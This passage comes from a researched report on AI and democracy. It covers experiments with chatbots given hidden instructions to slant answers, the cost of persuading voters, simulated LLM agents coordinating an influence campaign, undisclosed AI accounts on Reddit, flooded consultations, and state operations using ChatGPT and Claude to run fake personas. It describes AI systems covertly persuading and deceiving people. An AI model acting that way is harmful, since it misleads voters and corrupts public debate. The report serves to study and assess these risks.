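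The main experiment did not test how much a slanted assistant could shift opinions once the subject had come up, but a pilot on the same service came closer. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. At random, it either followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. A hidden slant therefore seems considerably more effective in answers about a topic than in asides, though a company would have to keep it up until close to polling day.

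### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter this way cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising.

They tried three ways of recruiting people. With advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook, each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for running the model. The cost fell to $2.64 when they offered people $1 to take part, and to $2.39 when they recruited from Prolific, a paid survey panel. In their first experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. Gaining one supporter therefore takes about 20 conversations and costs between $48 and $74, depending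 on the recruitment method.

A campaign ad video had a similar lasting effect in the experiment, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of that effect would survive in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the effect to 0.05 points. At that rate, a campaign needs 2,000 views to persuade one person, which cost $100 at 5 cents a view.

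They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and AI's apparent advantage depends on this choice. With the experts' median answer, the advertisement costs only about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost would rise to between roughly $340 and $530. That reduction may be too large, because someone who chooses to start a conversation probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to finish, but some reduction seems right. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, points out that the AI may have seemed more neutral to people in a scientific study than it would elsewhere.

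Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment to talk to the chatbot, only 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. On the researchers' assumptions, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes, and using every American on Prolific would gain 5,500. They count a change of mind about a policy as a vote, but a person can come to support lower college fees for immigrants and still vote for the same candidate.

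The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 moved support on the immigration question by about 20 points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13 in the earlier work. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third. But recruitment accounted for nearly all of the cost, and better models would not necessarily make it easier.

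### From opinions to votes

An invented referendum shows what these figures could mean at the ballot box. Ten million people vote, and a proposal is losing by 1 percentage point, with 4.95 million in favour and 5.05 million against. To win, its supporters need just over 50,000 people to switch from no to yes. The number they gain is:

votes moved = people targeted × share exposed × effect on those exposed

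Suppose 4 million of the voters use an assistant whose owner secretly favours the proposal, and half of them already support it, leaving 2 million to convert. The stealth experiment found a shift of about 1 point across the whole group, or roughly 2 points among the half that heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. The first row of the table uses those two figures, and the last uses the response rate and lasting effect from the 2025 cost study. The other inputs are invented.

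| Scenario | People targeted | Share exposed | Effect on those exposed | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant makes passing remarks | 2 million | 50% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Fewer openings arise | 2 million | 10% | 2% | 4,000 |
| Voters resist more | 2 million | 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Assistant argues openly and at length | 2 million | 50% | 10% | 100,000 |
| Campaign advertises a chatbot to all voters | 10 million | 0.9% | 5% | 4,500 |

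Only open argument changes the result. With a 2% effect, the owner would move only 40,000 votes by reaching all 2 million people, which is too few. Multiplying the experiment's 1-point figure by the share of people exposed would be a mistake, because that figure already includes people who never encountered the topic.

The uncertainty matters more than the central estimate. The confidence interval for the stealth effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Across 2 million people, that ranges from a loss of 32,000 votes to a gain of 74,000, and a gain of 74,000 would be enough to win the referendum.

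The gain shrinks if a rival assistant argues against the proposal to 1.5 million of its supporters, with the same exposure and effect. If both assistants make only passing remarks, the rival wins back 15,000 votes and the net gain falls from 20,000 to 5,000. If both argue openly, the gain falls from 100,000 to 25,000, which is no longer enough for the proposal to pass. In a contested campaign, a large persuasion effect may therefore matter less than having a much bigger audience than the other side.

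### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that these effects probably do carry over. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, also observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under enforced exposure. The evidence supports the conclusion well for a company that quietly adds one instruction to its chatbot. The researchers tested stealth and overt persuasion on the same policy, with people from the same pool, and tried hard to help the stealth version succeed. Survey experiments remain a reasonable guide to what happens once a voter is in a persuasive conversation.

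Velez and colleagues tested one issue and one instruction, so their results are harder to generalise. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people have firmer views. On the other hand, their instruction was deliberately restrained, and they did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could slant its assistant's answers across many topics at once, although that would give outside auditors more chances to detect the bias.

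Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant they trust. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up, but the chatbot argued its assigned side only about 1.2 times per person in that time, so the study barely tested repetition. People who trusted the service at the start moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021, though the difference could easily be chance. Repeated arguments might add up over the years, or the effect of each might fade before the next arrives, as the decline in the social-media pilot suggests.

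Even a very small effect could matter if an assistant has enough users. In another invented example, 100 million voters use the same assistant, half of them oppose its owner's side, and 0.5% of those opponents switch, which moves 250,000 votes. A dominant assistant might have no rival of similar size to offset that shift. An experiment like this one would probably miss such a small effect. It would need roughly 150,000 people to complete the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in support, and this one had 2,566.

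## How could AI agents fake public agreement or swamp institutions?

Language models can already pass as people in an online forum, and in simulations they coordinate a campaign without human direction. There is no good public evidence yet that a large group of them has changed what a real community believes. Institutions that have to read whatever the public sends them are more vulnerable, because a flood of messages can overload them or distort their view of public opinion even if it persuades nobody.

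### How an AI swarm would work

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make the fullest case for concern. An AI swarm is a set of AI-run accounts with separate personas that coordinate towards one goal. Each account keeps its identity and memory over time. The accounts vary their wording and tone, adapt to how people and platforms respond, and need little human supervision. They can operate on several platforms at once.

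Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same message on a fixed schedule. A swarm of AI agents would look more like a group of neighbours. Suppose someone wants to stop a town from closing a street to cars. Months beforehand, AI-run accounts join local groups and chat about football and bin collections. When the plan comes up, one posts a concern about ambulance access and another claims to have once supported the idea. Other accounts in the swarm like these posts, so the platform shows them to more people. If only the ambulance argument gets a response, the swarm posts about it more often.

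The aim is to create synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms of AI agents that harass a politician or journalist until the target leaves public life, or that erode trust in election officials until people accept a postponed vote.

Much of this is a forecast, and the article calls its routes to harm "conditional claims". It does document that deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images of things that did not happen) appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns, and that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. One operator running thousands of personas is still a projection, as is a swarm running millions of small tests to find the wording that works best.

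### Why a crowd persuades

Other people's opinions can be useful evidence. If many neighbours independently say that a junction is dangerous, it probably is. People also go along with a group because they dislike standing out. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judging the length of a line gave an obviously wrong answer roughly a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. They conformed far less when even one other person gave the right answer, which suggests that a fake crowd is less powerful where real people visibly disagree with it.

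A determined minority can also change a group's norms. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and others, in which online groups settled on a name for a pictured face. When about a quarter of the members insisted on a different name, the rest tended to adopt it. But the players earned money by matching one another, while voters get no such reward for agreeing with strangers about immigration. Neither experiment used AI accounts.

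Fake voices also make a crowd's judgment less accurate. Suppose 101 residents each judge whether the street closure would lengthen ambulance journeys, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, their mistakes partly cancel out, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 30 fake residents who always give the wrong answer join them, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, even though the fakes make up less than a quarter of the crowd. Anyone who mistakes the 131 accounts for independent people will put a lot of trust in a majority that is usually wrong.

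Real residents copy one another and read the same news, so an honest crowd would reach the right answer less than 98% of the time. The number of fakes needed grows with the size of the crowd. Among 10,000 people with the same 60% accuracy, right answers would outnumber wrong ones by about 2,000, so an operator would need about that many fake accounts to cancel the lead. A local group or a little-noticed consultation is therefore a much easier target than a national debate.

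### Agents that coordinate without being told how

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated an influence operation on a small social network. Ten AI agents acted as operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation three times each, with 50 rounds per run. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they met every five rounds to review results and agree on tactics.

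Nobody told the operators how to coordinate, but even in the first version, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. That share rose to 96% in the second version, when they knew who their teammates were, and was 94% in the third, when they also held meetings, so adding meetings made little difference to it. Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first version and 1.19 times in the third. However, the operators did not draw more comments or reach a wider mix of users.

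These results are better evidence about the operators than about the public, because the ordinary users were also language models, with profiles based on real Twitter users, and real voters may respond differently. Operators made up a fifth of the network, a far larger share than a campaign could expect on a major platform. Users may also repeat a hashtag without agreeing with it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) summarises other simulations, which suggest that groups of language models can spontaneously develop shared conventions and biases.

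### A secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, without telling them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies and a language model picked the best. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and the system typically waited about 15 minutes before posting.

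| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the person's inferred age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's past successes | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as people. That probably overstates its advantage over a serious human opponent, because the 3% rate for people covers all direct replies to a post, including careless ones. The tailored replies still outperformed about 98% of the forum's most successful users. More seriously, the team excluded every post its author later deleted, leaving only 478. This would inflate the AI's success rate if people who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts. The Decoder reported 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though the accounts often commented more than once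 on the same post.

People also come to this forum to have their views challenged, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. For swarms, it matters more that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and that the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The experiment is good evidence that AI can join a community and build a reputation there. It did not test synthetic consensus, because the accounts persuaded people with arguments and did not pose as a crowd that agreed.

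The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and its moderators, who learned of the study only afterwards, said they would have refused permission. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The researchers' instructions falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, iAfrica reported. The team defended the work by citing its potential benefits, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025). The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later said that the researchers would not publish the results, so the evidence from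 the best-known field test of undisclosed AI persuasion is a four-page draft and its figures.

### Letters, complaints and consultations

Writing to a politician or objecting to a proposed rule used to take some effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this effort worked as a filter. It kept submissions to a number officials could read, and it made a long, careful letter a sign that the writer cared. AI weakens both effects by making letters easier to write, even when every letter comes from a real person with a sincere opinion. Reading 20,000 comments at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. An agency can use AI to sort the comments, but then the system's errors affect whose comments get attention.

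In an early test in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. A reply shows that an office took the email for a constituent's, but not that the email influenced a vote.

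Such letters are now routine. Holly Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, says AI had a part in half the emails her office receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the British newspaper. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for similar surges in 12 countries and found 84 cases that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, including comments on local plans in Britain and on Japan's energy strategy. In nearly all of them, people used a chatbot to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT, and the study does not show how much of the increase AI caused. Most cases concerned courts, benefits and other services, where people often have money at stake, rather than politics.

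Faked submissions are a different problem and don't require advanced AI. In 2023 the British government asked the public about restrictions on disposable vapes, among other measures. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that officials later identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Four in five genuine respondents supported restrictions, but support would have looked closer to one in five if officials had counted every response.

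Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that the bots' responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that nearly all the bots answered the same three questions. A simple script could have done that, although some press coverage blamed "AI bots". The pattern presumably made the bots easy to catch, and the government discarded their answers and went ahead with the ban. Nobody has identified the sender. A language model could have removed the most obvious clue by giving each fake respondent different answers and a plausible personal story.

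A case in California came closer to success. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech. The regulator asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments in their names. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and some people may have forgotten clicking a link. The comments may have mattered in such a close vote, but there is no proof that they changed any board member's mind. State lawmakers have asked for an investigation, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney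 General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

### Could a fake crowd find an audience and avoid detection?

New accounts start with no followers, and the Internet Research Agency's narrow reach in 2016 suggests that many never gain the audience they need. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slow pace of human operators. That would help an operation produce and test more material, but it would not by itself attract an audience. Followers matter less on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where a stranger's reply goes straight to the person who asked for it, and they don't matter at all in a public consultation.

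Platforms may also catch the accounts by looking for unusually similar behaviour. The simulated operators would have been easy to find this way. On a scale where 1 means the same content, their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity to one another, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents. But their instructions did not tell them to avoid detection, and a swarm that varied its style and timing would be harder to spot. Stricter detection also risks silencing real people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* stresses that not all coordination is manipulative, and members of a genuine campaign often post the same slogan on the same day. No one knows how well platforms would do against a careful swarm, because they can report only the operations they catch (covered in the next section).

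A third reason for doubt is that people tend to discount strangers. The Reddit users did not ignore them, and in the survey experiments people changed their views after talking with an anonymous partner. But in both settings, people were given arguments they could judge. None of these studies tested the central question about synthetic consensus, which is whether 50 AI accounts that merely agree with each other persuade people more than one account with a good argument. A fair test would show people the same arguments from different numbers of apparent strangers, on a subject they care about, and measure their views again weeks later.

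People will probably become more sceptical as they learn how common AI accounts are. That would weaken synthetic consensus, but it would also hurt honest campaigners. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots, and that some operators of AI accounts may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. A council that has been fooled once may pay less attention to the next 500 objections, even if each comes from a different resident.

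## What have AI influence operations and AI campaign material done so far?

Propagandists in China, Russia and Iran now use AI routinely, but most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. Nobody has shown that any of these operations decided an election. Open use of AI in campaigning has grown much faster. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterms. About 90% of those advertisements came from the side that lost, but we cannot tell from the result whether they helped, hurt or made no difference.

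### How far an operation spreads

Much of the evidence on covert operations comes from AI companies, which find propagandists among their users, ban them and publish their findings. OpenAI judges how far an operation spread using the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company.

| Category | How far the material travels |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
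| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people, who repeat it |
| 6 | Governments or others, who act on it, or any operation that calls for violence |

The scale does not measure how many people saw the material or whether it changed anyone's mind. One article in a regional newspaper can move an operation up to Category 4, while an operation whose posts get hundreds of thousands of views stays in Category 3 if no news outlet repeats them.

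### A Chinese operation described by its own staff

The fullest public account of a state influence operation comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). It describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish internal status reports on what the person called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to these reports, one province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams. The operations used thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 different tactics.

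In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run, so ChatGPT's refusal may have hindered the operation very little.

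The campaign seems to have failed. OpenAI traced its hashtag and found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views each, posts on X that mostly drew no response, and a cartoon on the art site Pixiv that was the most viewed of its kind, with 108 views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The user's unit had little more success overall. It counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

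Its harassment of individual dissidents may have done more damage. View counts are a poor measure of such harassment because it can succeed by silencing one person. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostors. The user also described using AI-made "screenshots" as false evidence in complaints to platforms, and claimed that some targets had posted less or stopped entirely.

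OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two smaller Chinese campaigns. In the first, operators who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They attached comic strips made with ChatGPT and links to genuine news stories. The second campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and belonged to a network that also falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the first campaign and rated the second Category 1.

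OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and was itself a target of the second campaign. The report describes an attempt to exploit worries that Americans already had, and hardly anybody noticed the attempt. It does not show that opposition to data centres is a foreign invention, although readers could easily draw that conclusion.

### Followers mattered more than the text

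A Russian operation that OpenAI named Fish Food used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for other accounts with no open connection to it. In one case, a user produced seven posts from a single request, and six of them later appeared on X under different accounts.

| | Most-viewed post | Least-viewed post |
|---|---|---|
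| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views of the post | over 150,000 | 57 |

The same model wrote both posts at the same moment, so the use of AI cannot explain the difference. OpenAI concludes that the account's popularity was probably the main cause. That is sensible, though the evidence is only six posts that were not identically worded. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers as the smaller one but about 2,600 times as many views, so something else, such as the platform's recommendations or luck, may also have helped.

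If follower numbers matter most, propagandists who use AI still have to build an audience, buy one or use someone else's. Rybar already had a large audience. One user's plans went well beyond posting and included a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project was budgeted at up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that any of this took place, and it put Fish Food at the top of Category 3.

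### Borrowing a newspaper's audience

Operations without followers have sometimes placed articles in real news outlets. A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote commentaries that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. African news sites ran many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

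Another operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles seem to have reached regional news sites. An Iranian operation revealed in October 2026 used a similar method, getting real outlets to publish articles under the names of invented journalists.

OpenAI rated the Godsin and Rudnev operations at the low end of Category 4, above Fish Food, although each had far fewer followers on social media. The rating makes sense if the worry is credibility, because readers have more reason to trust a newspaper than an anonymous account. But it is a poor guide to influence, since nobody knows how many people read the articles.

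OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate Russian operation. To give itself authority, the operation created the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and the institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that it had copied 34 from elsewhere. It credited some to the wrong author, including a piece on migration that it attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

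ChatGPT played only a small part in this operation. The operators used it mainly to write posts promoting the website and to create logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The posts got few views, while the channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Investigators found the rest of the operation through the posts written with ChatGPT.

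### AI as the manager of fake accounts

In those cases people ran the campaigns and used AI to write some of the text. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service running political campaigns for several clients had given AI a larger role. The service controlled more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. It used Claude to write in each persona's voice and to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. Anthropic judged that the service preferred long-term relationships to sudden popularity, so the lack of viral posts is weak evidence that it failed.

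This is the closest documented case to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues predict, although it was far smaller and people still set its political aims. It also shows that persistent AI-controlled personas were already a commercial product in early 2025.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious system that collects data on individuals, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to write tailored messages for realistic fake accounts. Researchers at Vanderbilt University made the documents public in August 2025. The company had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. According to the researchers, it had already run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build, but they are a sales pitch and probably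 exaggerate how well the product works. The researchers reported no campaign against American voters, and experiments suggest that tailoring messages to individuals adds very little to their effect.

### What the record leaves out

An AI company can see what people ask its own models, but not what they ask a rival's models or models running on their own computers. Social media companies can see the accounts that post the material, but not the AI requests that produced it. OpenAI found Dr Godsin's author only after a lead from Meta, and it found that the same user had moved work between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Chinese operators' use of DeepSeek and Qwen became known only because one operator also used ChatGPT to edit reports.

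The record includes only operators who were exposed, and many of them were clumsy. The Burke Institute called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light, and one of the associated channels promised Americans "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The exposed cases therefore probably understate what a careful operator can do. Status reports may overstate what operations achieved, because officials have reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

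Independent researchers have not been able to fill the gap. Brookings noted that its database of AI-made election material and three others each held fewer than 100 examples a few months before the 2024 US presidential election. A Purdue University team with a wider scope had collected just under 500 examples, going back to 2017. These collections depend heavily on what people noticed and reported, so they are little help in estimating how common such material is.

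*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said that all three countries were active online and that Russia was the most aggressive. Officials feared that these countries would use their AI-planned propaganda methods in the midterms, but even non-public intelligence reportedly left it unclear whether they were already doing so. Cooperation between federal agencies, states and technology companies had also weakened by then, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This makes it more likely that some operations went unnoticed.

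An operation large enough to sway millions of voters would need a lot of visible material, so someone would probably find it, but one that swayed a few thousand people in a close local race might be indistinguishable from ordinary politics.

### The elections of 2024

Deepfakes seem to have disrupted the elections of 2024 less than many experts expected, though it was the first big election year after image and voice generators became widely available. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in campaigns, but PolitiFact called its retrospective "Not the AI election". Campaigns held back because they feared a bad reaction from voters and the press, and people who wanted to mislead the public mostly used older tricks, such as real pictures with false captions. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European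 elections.

Some uses were open and even playful. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used a video in which an AI recreation of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates, according to NPR (2024). Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, then won the presidency. He had many other advantages, so the video's effect on the result is impossible to judge.

People most often cite Romania's 2024 presidential election as proof that online manipulation can overturn an election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, came first in the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. Romania's intelligence services then released documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that involved about 25,000 accounts and payments to influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the second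 round.

The court cited opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", as well as undeclared campaign funding. However, the published documents did not explain what AI had done. Networks of accounts and paid influencers can promote a candidate without AI, and TikTok's recommendation system may have been responsible for much of the promotion. Responsibility for the campaign is also disputed. Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu to money from the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. No public evidence shows how many votes any of this changed. The manipulation certainly gave the court grounds to cancel an election, which would be Category 6 on the Breakout Scale even if no voters were persuaded.

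### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 American campaigns had become much less cautious about using AI. The figures below come mostly from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising.

| 2026 | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | From the Republican side | No notice that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | 52% |
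| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million | over 80% | over 70% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | 90% | not given |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), and the share without a notice from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The party share for October comes from the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The final total comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*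 (Deck, 2026).

Deck adds that the total was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. That implies campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because they started from so little. The money also paid for showing the advertisements, which may have cost very little to make with AI.

The true total is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's viewing. It can easily miss one in which AI altered a background or a voice, and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. This method could also distort the party split if one side's AI use is more flagrant and so easier to spot. But it would take many undetected Democratic advertisements to close a gap this wide, and Democrats deliberately avoided the technology. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), quoting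 the Washington Post, reports that they presented the Republican advertisements as a sign of a party that "doesn’t care about the truth".

Most of the advertisements were attacks. The best-known one targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, showed him in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music* about transgender children. Tuquero (2026) reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* that it was viewed millions of times online. The group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Other advertisements placed Democrats beside unpopular figures from their own party. None of these counts as an influence operation if the sponsor gives its name. Talarico was also the target of a covert fake video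 with links to Russia, and some chatbots repeated the video's claims (see the next section).

Campaigns also used AI in ways voters could not see. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that used simulated voters to predict how people would respond to an advertisement or a news event. If the predictions helped them choose better messages, the effect would appear in advertisements that researchers would not label as AI-made.

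### Did the advertisements work?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Talarico won in Texas. Javaid (2026) concluded that AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but will probably continue. Republican strategists interviewed for the article said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

The verdict may be right, but election results alone can't establish it, because they don't show how the same candidates would have done with ordinary advertisements. Comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't mostly means comparing Republicans with Democrats, in a year when voters were turning against Republicans for many other reasons.

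Comparing Republicans with one another removes that problem but creates another, because desperate campaigns may be more willing to take risks. Suppose AI advertisements improve a candidate's margin by 1 point, and only candidates who are 6 points behind use them. Those candidates lose by 5 points, while candidates who are 2 points behind and do not use AI lose by 2. A simple comparison would suggest that AI reduced its users' margins by 3 points, when it actually improved them by 1.

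The effect may also be too small to detect. Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaign advertising costs about $100 for each person it persuades. That figure is very uncertain, but at that price $187 million would persuade 1.87 million people. If AI made the advertisements 10% more persuasive, the same money would persuade another 187,000 people, spread across all the races in the country. That could decide a few very close contests without showing up in national results.

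The Republican defeat rules out some of the larger claims about AI advertisements. If they could reliably shift a race by ten points, the party that ran nearly all of them would probably not have lost so badly. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that Democrats also did better than the polls had predicted, which would be surprising if a late rush of AI advertisements had been very effective. The result is still compatible with a gain of a point or two, no effect, or a backlash that made the defeat slightly worse.

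There is reason to take the backlash seriously. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI is one thing the right and left agree on. But people can dislike a technique and still respond to it. In the same article, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said an advertisement's emotional effect can last even when viewers know it is synthetic.

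FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that AI campaign videos are made less to persuade voters than to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate, which brings in followers and donations. It draws on the campaign of Spencer Pratt, the Republican in the Los Angeles mayoral race, whose national profile was of limited use because only the city's residents could vote. Money raised through the videos could still pay for conventional campaigning, so judging them only by whether they change minds would miss part of their value to a candidate.

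A campaign could settle much of this by showing an AI-made advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others, spending the same amount on each, and comparing the results.

### Denying what is real

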